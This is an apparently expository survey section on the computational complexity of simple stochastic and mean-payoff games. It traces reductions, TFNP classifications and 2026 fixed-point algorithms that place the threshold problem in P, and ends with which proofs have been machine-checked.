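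A factor proves that a number is not prime. In 1975, Vaughan Pratt found short certificates for primes. For example, dividing the powers 3, 3², 3³, … by 7 leaves the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The remainder 1 first appears at the sixth power, which is possible only if 7 is prime. For a large prime p, listing all p − 1 powers would take too long, so the certificate includes the prime factors of p − 1. The verifier then only has to check that the remainder is 1 at the power p − 1 and is not 1 at the power (p − 1)/q for any prime factor q. A smaller certificate of the same kind proves that each q is prime.

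In 1996, Zwick and Paterson named primality as one of the few problems that, like mean-payoff games, were in both NP and coNP but not known to be in P. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time algorithm for primality.

Deciding whether a number has a prime factor below a given limit also lies in both classes, because the list of prime factors from the previous section proves the answer either way. Peter Shor found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for quantum computers in 1994, but nobody has published one for ordinary computers, even though the security of the widely used RSA encryption system depends on the difficulty of factoring. Simple stochastic games were in the same position for more than thirty years, until the algorithmic results of 2026.

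### At least as hard as everything in P

A problem is *P-hard* if every problem in P can be translated into it by a procedure that uses at most a constant times log n bits of memory on an input of length n. Without such a limit, almost every problem would be P-hard, because the translation could solve the original problem itself.

The threshold problem is P-hard because we can reduce a standard P-complete problem to it, that of deciding whether a circuit of AND and OR gates outputs "true" for given inputs. Each OR gate becomes a state of Max and each AND gate a state of Min, with arrows to the gates or inputs that feed into it. True inputs become the target and false inputs become the losing sink. The token starts at the output gate. At an OR gate whose output is true, Max can move to a true gate or input. At an AND gate whose output is true, everything that feeds into it is true, so Min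 has to move to a true gate or input as well. If the circuit outputs "true", Max can therefore make the token reach the target, and the value is 1. By the same reasoning, the value is 0 if the circuit outputs "false".

These games have no random states and no cycles, so we can solve them by working backwards. P-hardness mainly suggests that we can't divide the work efficiently among many processors. If we could solve one P-hard problem extremely fast this way, we could do the same for every problem in P.

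Condon's 1992 paper showed exactly how hard simple stochastic games are by proving that the threshold problem is complete for the class of problems solved by *randomised alternating machines* with logarithmic space. Such a machine can read its input but not write on it, and its working memory holds at most a constant times log n bits, where n is the length of the input. Max chooses what the machine does at some steps, Min chooses at others, and a fair coin decides the rest. The machine accepts an input if Max can make the probability of acceptance greater than 1/2.

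The machine can store the index of a game's current state in this memory, so it can follow the token through any game it receives as input. Conversely, a memory of 3·log₂ n bits has only n³ possible contents. If we treat each possible situation of the machine as a state, its computation on an input becomes a simple stochastic game of polynomial size.

Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that without the coin, these machines decide exactly the problems in P. With the coin but only one player, they still decide only problems in P, because their games are MDPs. A polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games would prove that the coin doesn't let the machines decide any more problems, even with both players.

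### From parity games to simple stochastic games

Among games without random states, parity games can be translated into mean-payoff games, and mean-payoff games into discounted games, which can then be translated into simple stochastic games. An efficient algorithm for any type of game in this chain also solves the types before it.

The first step, described in the previous section, gives each visit to a state with priority p a reward of nᵖ or −nᵖ. With n = 100 states and priorities up to 10, the rewards can be as large as 10²⁰, but writing one down takes only 21 decimal digits.

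The second step replaces the mean payoff with a discounted payoff. Let the rewards be whole numbers between −W and W. Zwick and Paterson prove that the discounted value, multiplied by 1 − β, differs from the mean-payoff value by at most 2n(1 − β)W. The difference is small because, under pure stationary strategies, the token enters a cycle within n steps. The steps before the cycle have total weight at most n(1 − β), and the remaining weight is spread almost evenly over the cycle.

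If β = 1 − 1/(4n³W), the difference is at most 1/(2n²). The mean-payoff value is a fraction with denominator at most n, and two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/(n(n − 1)) apart, so rounding to the nearest one gives the exact value. For example, with ten states and W = 5, the difference is at most 0.005, while the possible values are at least 1/90 (about 0.011) apart.

The third step turns rewards into chances of winning. We first rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. A move from x to y with rescaled reward w then leads

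- to y with probability β,
- to the target with probability (1 − β)w,
- to the losing sink with probability (1 − β)(1 − w).

If the original rewards range from −5 to 5, a reward of 3 becomes w = 0.8. With β = 0.9, the game then continues to y with probability 0.9, Max wins with probability 0.08, and Max loses with probability 0.02. Max's chance of winning after the move is (1 − β)w + βv(y), which is also the move's value in the discounted game if we multiply all payoffs by 1 − β. Both games therefore have the same optimality equations. The new game is a stopping game, so these equations have only one solution, and the two games have the same values.

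If the game may use only fair coins, we have to simulate these probabilities with them. Condon's original method could need extra states in proportion to the denominators. Zwick and Paterson reduced this to the number of binary digits, which is 20 for a denominator of one million. Without this improvement, the translation could take exponential time.

### Why chance makes the payoffs equivalent

Zwick and Paterson believed that mean-payoff games without random states were easier than simple stochastic games. They had a *pseudopolynomial* algorithm for these mean-payoff games, which is fast when the rewards are small numbers. It finds the best total reward over 4n³W steps, divides by the number of steps, and rounds. Its running time is proportional to n³mW, where m is the number of arrows. This is polynomial if all the rewards are −1, 0 or 1, but a reward with 100 digits makes the algorithm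 too slow to use.

With random states, small numbers don't make the problem easier. Gurvich and Miltersen prove that a pseudopolynomial algorithm for stochastic mean-payoff games would yield a polynomial-time one. We can translate any such game into a simple stochastic game, where every reward is 0 or 1 and every coin is fair. The translation replaces the long numbers of the original game with additional states, so a pseudopolynomial algorithm runs in polynomial time on the result.

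Their proof is a cycle of three reductions. Choosing a discount factor above the Blackwell threshold reduces a stochastic mean-payoff game to a discounted game. The third step above, which also works with random states, reduces the discounted game to a simple stochastic game. Putting a reward of 1 on the target's loop reduces the simple stochastic game to a mean-payoff game. In 2009, Andersson and Miltersen extended the equivalence to stochastic parity games and to games with several final states with different payoffs.

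An algorithm for one of these games therefore works for all of them. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* gave a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games in October 2026, and the equivalence extends it to the other payoffs. The paper also lists problems outside game theory that are equivalent to mean-payoff games without random states. One is deciding whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution in *tropical* arithmetic, where taking a maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication.

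Polynomial-time translations can rank problems by difficulty only if some of the problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Otherwise, a translation can solve the given instance of one problem and output an instance of another with the same answer.

### Harder problems that contain the games

Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra (2024) translate all these games into *semidefinite programs*, which generalize linear programs, in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming*. Besides linear constraints, a semidefinite program can require a symmetric table of numbers to be positive semidefinite. For a 2×2 table with y₁ and y₂ on the diagonal and y₀ in the other two places, this means that y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₀² ≤ y₁y₂.

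They start with a stopping game and replace the optimality equations with inequalities. The fifth section's argument for linear programs shows that any list satisfying v ≤ Tv is at most the list of values. The value of a state is therefore at least c exactly when these inequalities have a solution that gives the state at least c. A linear program can express the inequalities at Min's states and at random states. But at Max's states, x₀ ≤ max(x₁, x₂) means that x₀ is at most x₁ or at most x₂, and a linear program can't express this "or".

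To get around this, we replace each unknown x with y = Bˣ, where B is a very large number:

| Inequality | After the replacement |
|---|---|
| x₀ ≤ min(x₁, x₂) | y₀ ≤ y₁ and y₀ ≤ y₂ |
| x₀ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 | y₀² ≤ y₁y₂ |
| x₀ ≤ max(x₁, x₂) | y₀ ≤ y₁ + y₂, approximately |

The last line lets x₀ exceed the maximum by up to log_B 2, which is at most 0.001 when B = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But a game's value can be exponentially close to the threshold, so B may need exponentially many digits. Sven Schewe had used the same replacement in 2009 for games without random states, and his linear programs contained numbers of this length.

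Small semidefinite programs can describe huge numbers. If the first number is 2 and each of ten constraints makes the next number at least the square of the previous one, the last number must be at least 2¹⁰²⁴. Bodirsky and colleagues use duality to write a small program that defines the huge numbers they need.

A polynomial-time algorithm for semidefinite programs would therefore solve the games, but an algorithm for the games doesn't solve semidefinite programs. In 2024, it was still unclear whether deciding if a semidefinite program has a solution is in NP. Motakuri Ramana showed in 1997 that this problem is either in both NP and coNP or in neither.

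*One-Counter Stochastic Games* (Brázdil, Brožek and Etessami, 2010) adds to the game a counter that each move can raise or lower by at most 1. Max wants the counter to reach 0. Brázdil, Brožek and Etessami prove that deciding whether the value is 1 lies in NP and coNP and is at least as hard as Condon's threshold problem.

To see why, suppose we link both final states of a stopping game back to the start. The counter falls by 1 whenever the token reaches the target and rises by 1 whenever it reaches the losing sink. If the value of the original game is at least 1/2, Max can make each round at least as likely to lower the counter as to raise it, so the counter reaches 0 with probability one. If the value is 0.4, Min can keep the probability of reaching the target at or below 0.4 in every round. From a starting value of 10, the counter then reaches 0 with probability at most (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or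 about 0.017.

The repetition turns a small difference in the original game into a large one. If we let the counter become negative and Max instead wants it to fall below every bound, the new game's value is 1 when the original value is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A rough estimate of the new value is therefore enough to solve Condon's problem. An ordinary game of polynomial size can keep score only up to a polynomial limit, which is too low if the original value is exponentially close to 1/2. Brázdil and colleagues knew of no translation in the other direction.

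### Problems that always have an answer

A game always has values and optimal strategies. Finding them is a problem in *TFNP*, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions we can check in polynomial time. If a problem in TFNP were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP, so the argument against NP-completeness applies to this search problem too.

Researchers divide TFNP into classes according to why a solution must exist:

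- *PPAD* contains problems that amount to following a line through an enormous graph. We know one end of the line, so there must be another.
- *PLS* contains local search problems, where we look for a solution that no small change can improve.
- *CLS*, short for "continuous local search", contains problems where we look for a point at which a continuous improvement rule makes no more progress.
- *Unique End of Potential Line* contains problems with a single line along which a number called the potential keeps rising. We look for the end of the line.

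In the last class, the input may break the promise that there is only one line. If it does, two points that provably lie on different lines also count as a solution.

Solving a game belongs to PLS because strategy iteration is a local search of this kind, and to PPAD because the solution of the optimality equations is a fixed point of Shapley's operator. In *Unique End of Potential Line*, Fearnley, Gordon and colleagues (2018) prove that solving parity, mean-payoff, discounted and simple stochastic games belongs to the last and smallest of the four classes. They translate simple stochastic games into a fixed-point problem for contractions, and the chain of translations above covers the other three types of game.

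Unique End of Potential Line is part of CLS, and in 2021 Fearnley and three other researchers proved that CLS consists of exactly the problems in both PPAD and PLS. Solving these games is therefore unlikely to be complete for either PPAD or PLS, because that class would then be contained in the other. By contrast, finding a stationary equilibrium in a discounted game is PPAD-complete when the players' interests are not opposed, as noted in the fourth section.

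Fearnley and colleagues suggest that the games may be easier than the hardest problems in Unique End of Potential Line, because a game's values are always unique and there is no promise that an input could violate. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2024) found further evidence in *Computing a Fixed Point of Contraction Maps in Polynomial Queries*. They prove that we can find an approximate fixed point of a contraction just by evaluating it at chosen points, and that the number of evaluations needed grows only polynomially with the number of unknowns and the number of digits of accuracy. The known fixed-point problems that are complete for these classes need exponentially many evaluations. Their method was still slow, because choosing each point took an exhaustive search, but they saw the result as a sign that a fast algorithm might exist.

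### Do the values reveal the strategies?

In a discounted game, the players only need to choose moves that attain the maximum or minimum in the optimality equations (see the second section). Finding these moves from the values takes time proportional to the size of the game.

In a simple stochastic game, Min can do the same, but Max may cycle forever, as in the first section's example where all states have value 1. To avoid this, we start with a set that contains only the target. We add a random state if one of its arrows leads into the set, one of Max's states if a move of highest value does, and one of Min's states if all its moves of lowest value do. At each of his states in the set, Max uses the move that brought it in. We eventually add every state with a positive value. If some were left out, Min could keep the token among those with the highest value unless Max moved to a state of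 lower value. Their true value would then be lower than the value we started with, which is impossible.

For the mean payoff, the values of the states don't always show which move is better. Suppose Max owns x and can move to y or z, which both lead straight back. Both arrows on the route through y have reward 2, and both on the route through z have reward 0. All three states have value 2, because Max can choose y on every later visit to x.

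The correction h from the third section distinguishes the move to y from the move to z. With h = 0 at x and y and h = −2 at z, moving to y gives 2 + 0 and moving to z gives 0 − 2. In *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, Dorfman and Zwick (2026) point out that optimal strategies are always easy to find from the values together with suitable corrections. They prove that finding the strategies from the values alone is as hard as solving the game from scratch, up to polynomial factors, even without random states. Marcello Mamino had proved a similar result in 2017 for games with random states.

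This is consistent with the equivalence between finding values and finding strategies from the first section. Given an algorithm for computing values, we can remove half of the moves at one of Max's states and compute the values again. If no value changes, Max can do without the removed moves. Otherwise, Max needs one of them, and we discard the other half instead. Three such tests reduce eight moves to one. But each test requires the values of a new game, which the original list doesn't provide.

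Dorfman and Zwick's proof starts from a game G with unknown values and a hypothetical routine that recovers strategies when every value is 0. They build a game of this kind in three steps:

1. They place a new state of Max on every arrow of G, from which Max can also jump to any original state at a very high cost. A single jump doesn't affect the long-run average, but jumping again and again would ruin it. Max can therefore jump once to a state of highest value, and all states now have the same value μ.
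2. They make a second copy in which the players swap roles and all rewards change sign, so every state has value −μ.
3. They combine the copies into one game in which the players alternate between making a move in one and a move in the other. Every value in the combined game is the average of μ and −μ, which is 0.

The values of the combined game are therefore known even though μ is not. But the strategies the routine returns may be hard to separate, because a player's move in one copy can depend on the token's position in the other. Dorfman and Zwick therefore test the moves at each state separately. They keep one move, delete the others, and run the routine on the resulting combined game. If it returns strategies that prove all values are still 0, the move belongs to an optimal strategy.

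If the move is bad, some values are no longer 0, and the routine may return a meaningless result or run forever. The algorithm avoids getting stuck by testing all the moves at a state in parallel, since at least one test must succeed. After finding optimal strategies for the game with jumps, it identifies some states of G that have the highest value, removes them, and repeats on the rest.

Knowing one player's optimal strategy doesn't make it easier to find the other's. Suppose every state has value 0, and we add a move from each of Min's states to a final state where the reward is always 0. Always taking this move is optimal for Min. But knowing this doesn't help us work out how Max should play if Min stays in the game, so finding an optimal strategy for Max is as hard as before.

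After OpenAI announced a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games, Dorfman and Zwick added a note that their reductions were still meaningful because the algorithm did not run in polynomial time. If it did, we could recover the strategies quickly by solving the whole game again.

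## Can the decision problem be solved in polynomial time?

The decision problem can be solved in polynomial time. In November 2026, Lu and colleagues published a lemma about fixed points that they had adapted from an OpenAI preprint. Applying it to Shapley's operator puts the threshold problem in P for any number of random states. Kalai also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for these games among that month's results. Several faster methods for finding fixed points preceded the lemma, most of them in 2026.

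### A contraction that barely contracts

In a discounted game, the list of values is the fixed point of Shapley's operator, which shrinks distances in the maximum norm by the factor β. Let γ = 1 − β. Value iteration needs a number of rounds proportional to (1/γ) · log(1/ε) to reach accuracy ε, and for an undiscounted game γ may have to be exponentially small (see the third section). In a polynomial-time method, the number of steps can grow with log(1/γ), the number of digits in γ, but not with 1/γ.

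The faster methods treat the game as a search for the fixed point v\* of a contraction f in a cube with one dimension per state. They can evaluate f at any point x, and each evaluation is informative because f always moves x in the right direction in the coordinate where x is furthest from v\*. Suppose x is below v\* by u in that coordinate. Since f shrinks distances, every coordinate of f(x) is within (1 − γ)u of v\*, so f(x) is less than u below v\* in that coordinate and therefore above x.

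In the other coordinates, f may move x away from v\*. For example, suppose v\* = (0.5, 0.5), β = 0.9 and x = (0, 0.4). The distance from x to v\* is 0.5, so both coordinates of f(x) lie between 0.05 and 0.95. The first coordinate must rise, but the second can fall from 0.4 to 0.1. Because we don't know v\*, we can't tell which coordinate moves toward it.

### Few evaluations, long computations

The 2024 method by Chen, Li and Yannakakis works without knowing which coordinate of x is furthest from v\*. In two dimensions, the two diagonal lines through x divide the square into left, right, upper and lower parts. If v\* is in the right-hand part, the horizontal coordinate is the furthest from v\*, so f(x) must lie to the right of x. If f(x) lies to the left instead, we can rule out the right-hand part. We can use the vertical coordinate to rule out the upper or lower part in the same way. In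 k dimensions there are 2k pyramid-shaped parts, and each evaluation rules out at least one of every opposite pair.

The best place to evaluate f is a *balanced point*, where opposite pyramids contain equal volumes of the region that is still possible. Each answer then removes at least half of that region. The improved version of the method needs a number of evaluations proportional to k · log(1/ε). With ten dimensions and an accuracy of one in a million, about 200 halvings are enough.

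Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a balanced point exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. The method searched for it by brute force, which can take (1/ε)ᵏ steps, or 10⁶⁰ in the example. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) gave a faster method in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*. They showed that a balanced point is itself a fixed point of a *nonexpansive* map, one that never increases distances in the maximum norm, so an algorithm that Spencer Shellman and Krzysztof Sikorski published in 2003 can find it approximately. The computing time falls to k · log(1/ε) raised to a power proportional to k, which no longer grows like 1/ε but is still exponential in the number of dimensions.

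### Solving a few dimensions at a time

The same paper proves a decomposition theorem that combines a fixed-point method for *a* dimensions with one for *b* dimensions into a method for *a* + *b* dimensions. The *b*-dimensional method runs on the last *b* coordinates. Each time it needs an evaluation, we fix those coordinates, use the *a*-dimensional method to find an approximate fixed point in the first *a* coordinates, and return the last *b* coordinates of *f* at the resulting point.

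A slice can have several approximate fixed points. If we choose among them carelessly, our answers may not fit any nonexpansive map, and the outer method may then fail. Chen and colleagues avoid this by requiring the inner solutions for any two outer points to be no farther apart than the outer points themselves. In the maximum norm, the points within a given distance of a point form a box with sides parallel to the axes. If every two boxes in a collection of such boxes overlap, they all have a point in common. So there is always a box of points that meet all the requirements so far, and the inner method searches only there.

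The numbers of evaluations multiply, because each outer evaluation starts a new inner search. Sebastian Haslebacher and Feodorov reduce this multiplication by grouping dimensions into blocks. With 100 dimensions, for example, we make ten blocks of ten, solve each block with a method that needs few evaluations, and combine the blocks with the theorem. The slow computations then involve only ten dimensions at a time, and the numbers of evaluations multiply across ten blocks rather than 100 dimensions. For k dimensions, the exponent falls from about k to about √k.

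For a simple stochastic game or a mean-payoff game with n states, this gives a running time of the input length raised to a power proportional to √n. Chen and colleagues describe it as the first deterministic algorithm with a subexponential bound for these games. Zwick's subexponential bounds, from the sixth section, are for a randomized algorithm.

### Quasipolynomial time

A running time is *quasipolynomial* if its exponent grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input length L. One example is L^(log₂ L), or 2^((log₂ L)²), which is 2¹⁰⁰ for L = 1,024 and 2¹²¹ for L = 2,048. This doubling of the input length multiplies the running time by about two million, whereas it would multiply L³ by eight and square 2^L.

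Parity games without random states were the first of these games to be solved in quasipolynomial time. In 2017, Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain, Bakhadyr Khoussainov, Wei Li and Frank Stephan showed how to summarise a play in a record of about log₂ n priorities. The record is detailed enough to show when a player who can win has done so. We can therefore add the record to the state and solve a new game in which Max has to reach a winning record. With d priorities, there are only about d^(log₂ n) possible records. Researchers later found other quasipolynomial methods for parity games, but these did not extend to mean-payoff games.

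That changed in October 2026, when OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results by an internal model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a family of quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. The strongest for this problem is in a preprint dated 5 October. Lu and colleagues report that it finds all states whose value is at least 0 in any perfect-information stochastic game with mean payoff, whole-number rewards and rational probabilities. It uses no randomness and needs at most 2^(O((log L)²)) bit operations, where O stands for a constant factor. To compare the value with another threshold c, we first subtract c from every reward. If c is a fraction, we then multiply all the rewards by its denominator.

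*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, by Ashkan Soleymani and Gabriele Farina, appeared in the same month and explains how its approach differs from OpenAI's. The OpenAI algorithms use the structure of the games, in particular that raising the entries of a list never lowers the entries that Shapley's operator produces from it. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm needs no such property and works for every nonexpansive map, even if we can only evaluate the map.

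The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point. In each round, it cuts an eighth off the cube's width in every dimension, choosing one end or the other for each. After 104 rounds, the cube is less than a millionth of its original width. A cut is a mistake only if it removes the fixed point, so the choice of end matters only when the fixed point is within an eighth of the cube's width from one end.

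To make these choices, the algorithm divides the coordinates into two halves, fixes one half at the centre of the search box, and solves the problem for the other half. It then swaps the halves and repeats. The two solutions identify the right end only if the fixed point is extremely close to it. Soleymani and Farina strengthen this weak test by *boosting*, a machine-learning technique. They repeat the test on many differently shaped boxes and take a majority vote.

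The total time is log(1/(γε)) raised to a power proportional to (log d)², where d is the number of dimensions. When γ and ε have polynomially many digits, this is 2 raised to a power of about (log d)³, which is a somewhat weaker bound than OpenAI's. Soleymani and Farina point out that a polynomial-time method for finding such fixed points would show that simple stochastic games, and the other games equivalent to them, can be solved in polynomial time.

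### Removing the random states one by one

The next result was for games with few random states. Lu and colleagues solve a mean-payoff game with k random states in N^(O(2ᵏ)) arithmetic operations, where N is the number of states plus the number of arrows plus 2. The number of operations does not depend on the size of the rewards or probabilities. Earlier methods for these games were only pseudopolynomial.

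Their algorithm replaces a random state with a final state that is worth x to Max, and then works out what x has to be. In the seven-state game, suppose we replace s. State b is then worth the smaller of x and 3/5, and a is worth 4/5 whatever x is. But the original rule for s requires its value to be 1/4 + (value of a)/2, which is 13/20. The error in our guess is

g(x) = 13/20 − x,

so the correct value is x\* = 13/20. In larger games, g can have many bends, but it always falls as x rises. Raising x by some amount cannot raise any other state's value by more than that amount, and discounting reduces the effect further. So g has exactly one zero, and its sign at any guess shows whether x\* is higher or lower.

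We could find x\* by repeated halving, but the number of rounds would depend on the number of digits. Lu and colleagues instead run the algorithm for the smaller game with x\* as an unknown. Every number in the calculation is then a multiple of x\* plus a known number. We can add and subtract such expressions without knowing x\*, so a problem arises only when the algorithm has to compare two of them.

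At state b, for example, Min's choice depends on whether x\* is above or below 3/5. We can find out without computing x\* by setting x = 3/5 and solving the smaller game with ordinary numbers. The error g(3/5) is 1/20, which is positive, so x\* is above 3/5 and Min should move to t.

Each comparison requires another run of the algorithm for the smaller game. The number of comparisons is at most that algorithm's running time, so each random state roughly squares the running time. If a game without random states took N³ operations, adding one random state would raise this to about N⁶, and adding five would raise it to about N⁹⁶. Some earlier methods for simple stochastic games have running times that grow more slowly with the number of random states, k, but they don't cover the mean payoff.

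Removing all the random states leaves a discounted game without chance. Lu and colleagues solve it by improving both players' strategies at the same time. Max's current strategy gives a lower bound on the value of each state, and Min's gives an upper bound. Let W be the largest gap between the two bounds at any state. The algorithm starts from the midpoints and looks for a correction at each state. Each correction must equal the best that the player's moves offer, given the corrections at the next states, limited to between −W/4 and W/4. Both players then switch moves wherever this improves their bounds, and the largest gap falls to at most W/2.

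Repeated halving doesn't take longer here when the numbers have more digits, as it normally would, because only certain gaps are possible. For example, in a small game with β = 1/2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, the gap between two strategies is either comparable to 10¹⁰⁰, comparable to 1, or zero. After a few halvings, a gap of the first size must drop to one of the smaller sizes. In general, the possible gaps fall into polynomially many groups, and a gap can be halved only polynomially many times within each group.

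For k = 0, the theorem gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games without random states. As recently as October 2026, Asadi and colleagues called the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm for these games a long-standing open problem. The theorem also places parity games without random states in P, because we can translate them into mean-payoff games.

### A polynomial-time method for fixed points

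The corrections in the last algorithm are a fixed point of a nonexpansive map. To find them, Lu and colleagues prove a general result, their Lemma 4. It covers any map f from the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ to itself that is nonexpansive in the maximum norm. If we can calculate f(x) to as many binary digits as we like, we can find a point x with

‖f(x) − x‖ ≤ 2^(−q)

in time polynomial in d and q. The lemma doesn't mention random states, or even games.

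The proof first deals with contractions, then covers nonexpansive maps by multiplying f by a number slightly below 1. It uses the fact that f moves the coordinate of x furthest from v\* in the right direction. The rest comes from a search method in OpenAI's preprint *Strongly polynomial linear programming* of 24 November 2026, which treats the coordinates of x as prices. The method must bring each price into a narrow hidden interval around the corresponding coordinate of v\*. After each proposal, every price is labelled "raise" or "lower". Only the label of the price furthest outside its interval has to be right, and the labels don't show which price that is.

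Recursion turns this single reliable label into many. Suppose y is a proposal, and a recursive search returns another list of prices x in which no price misses its interval by more than t. A price that is too low by more than t in y must be higher in x, because otherwise it would miss its interval by more than t in x as well. Comparing x with y therefore shows the right direction for every price that misses by more than t in y, not only for the worst one.

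The method chooses its proposals using a pool of *experts*, the term in online learning for competing rules for guessing. Each expert guesses a few of the hidden limits and has some wealth. The method proposes prices at which the experts' bids balance, so that no set of labels can increase their total wealth. Experts with correct guesses tend to gain from the labels. If the final prices still missed one of the intervals, these experts would have gained more than the total wealth in the pool, which is impossible. The pool is far too large to list, but the method can store experts with the same history of gains as a single entry.

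The depth of the recursion grows only like log d, and below the top level every search starts the same number of further searches, 524,289. A constant raised to a power proportional to log d is a power of d, so the total is polynomial. But the power is so high that the lemma matters for classifying the problem rather than for solving games in practice. The bound on the number of evaluations contains the factor d⁶⁰, which for ten dimensions is 10⁶⁰, the same as the brute-force figure in the earlier example. For 100 dimensions, d⁶⁰ is 10¹²⁰, while the brute-force figure is 10⁶⁰⁰.

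### From the lemma to the threshold problem

Lu and colleagues use the lemma only for games without random states, because they want a number of operations that doesn't depend on the number of digits. For games with any number of random states, they cite OpenAI's quasipolynomial algorithm and don't mention a polynomial one. But membership in P allows the running time to grow with the number of digits. We can therefore apply the lemma directly to Shapley's operator T for the whole game, random states included:

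1. If the payoff is not already discounted, choose a discount factor above the Blackwell threshold. The third section's bounds give one with polynomially many digits.
2. Multiply all rewards by (1 − β)/W, where W is the largest reward in absolute value. Each reward is then at most 1 − β in absolute value, so T maps lists with entries between −1 and 1 to lists of the same kind.
3. Use the lemma to find a list x with ‖Tx − x‖ ≤ 2^(−q).
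4. Round each entry of x to the only possible value near it. This gives the exact values v\* of the discounted game.
5. At each player's state, choose a move that attains the maximum or minimum in the optimality equations.
6. Calculate what these strategies achieve under the original payoff by solving the linear equations of a Markov chain, and compare the result with c.

If all the rewards are 0, every value is 0 and there is nothing to calculate. Otherwise, we have to check that the fourth step works with a reasonable q. A list that T hardly changes could still be far from the fixed point, because T barely shrinks distances when β is close to 1. By the triangle inequality,

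‖x − v\*‖ ≤ ‖x − Tx‖ + ‖Tx − Tv\*‖ ≤ 2^(−q) + β‖x − v\*‖,

and therefore

‖x − v\*‖ ≤ 2^(−q)/(1 − β).

So the error can be 1/(1 − β) times the change we measured. If 1 − β is 2^(−s), we lose s binary digits of accuracy, which we can recover by adding s to q. By the argument in the fifth section, rounding is safe once the error is below 1/(2D²), where D is a bound on the denominators of the values. This requires about 2 · log₂ D more digits. Both s and log₂ D are polynomial in the length of the input, so q is too.

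In the seven-state game, with a reward of 1 on the target's loop, we can take β = 1 − 2⁻³⁵. The target is worth 1 and the losing sink 0, so five values are unknown. Their denominators are at most D = 100 · 2¹⁷⁵, where the factor 100 comes from the probabilities, as in the sixth section, and the discount factor adds a factor of 2³⁵ for each unknown. It is therefore enough to set q = 400. Value iteration might need almost nine trillion rounds to reach the same accuracy, and halving 1 − β would double that number. With the lemma, halving 1 − β adds only one digit for the loss of accuracy and about ten for the longer denominators.

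All six steps take polynomial time, so the threshold problem is in P. The procedure also finds the exact values and uniformly optimal strategies. Only the third step is new. The other steps use facts that Condon, Andersson and Miltersen, and others had established by 2009, so Soleymani and Farina could say in October what such a method would imply.

The lemma also helps with Shapley's original games, in which the players move simultaneously. To evaluate the operator for these games, we solve a small matrix game at each state, which we can do in polynomial time with linear programming. The rounding step fails because the values can be irrational, but we can still approximate the values of a discounted game to any polynomial number of digits.

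### Which proofs a computer has checked

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) counts 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release and names two results with Lean proofs, the unique games conjecture and a faster method for multiplying matrices. According to *OpenAI Math Collection*, not every result in the release has a Lean proof, and OpenAI warns that some results without one could have issues. Whether the release's proofs are correct matters less for the game algorithms, because Soleymani and Farina obtained a quasipolynomial bound by a different method.

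Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the proofs of 24 November are machine-checked. That batch includes the linear programming preprint, the source of the search method. Huiberts confirms that the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture has a Lean certificate. Lu and colleagues adapted the search method and give a conventional written proof of their version and of Lemma 4. The papers by Chen and colleagues and by Soleymani and Farina also contain conventional proofs.

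### What happens to the certificates?

The argument that placed the threshold problem in NP and coNP is still correct, but membership in P is a stronger result because every problem in P belongs to both classes. The problem is also P-hard, as the previous section showed, so it is *P-complete*, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in P. Condon's randomised alternating machines therefore decide exactly the problems in P, and the coin does not let them decide any others.

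The case against NP-completeness also becomes stronger. If the threshold problem were NP-complete, P would now equal NP, whereas before it followed only that NP would equal coNP. The new consequence is stronger because P = NP implies NP = coNP.

Certificates also remain useful for checking answers. The new method's bound has a factor of d⁶⁰, so nobody will run it on a large game, and people will go on using strategy iteration and other methods that are usually fast. If such a program returns a strategy for each player, we can check the strategies by finding the best response to each, as in the seventh section. If both best responses give the same value, that is the value of the game.
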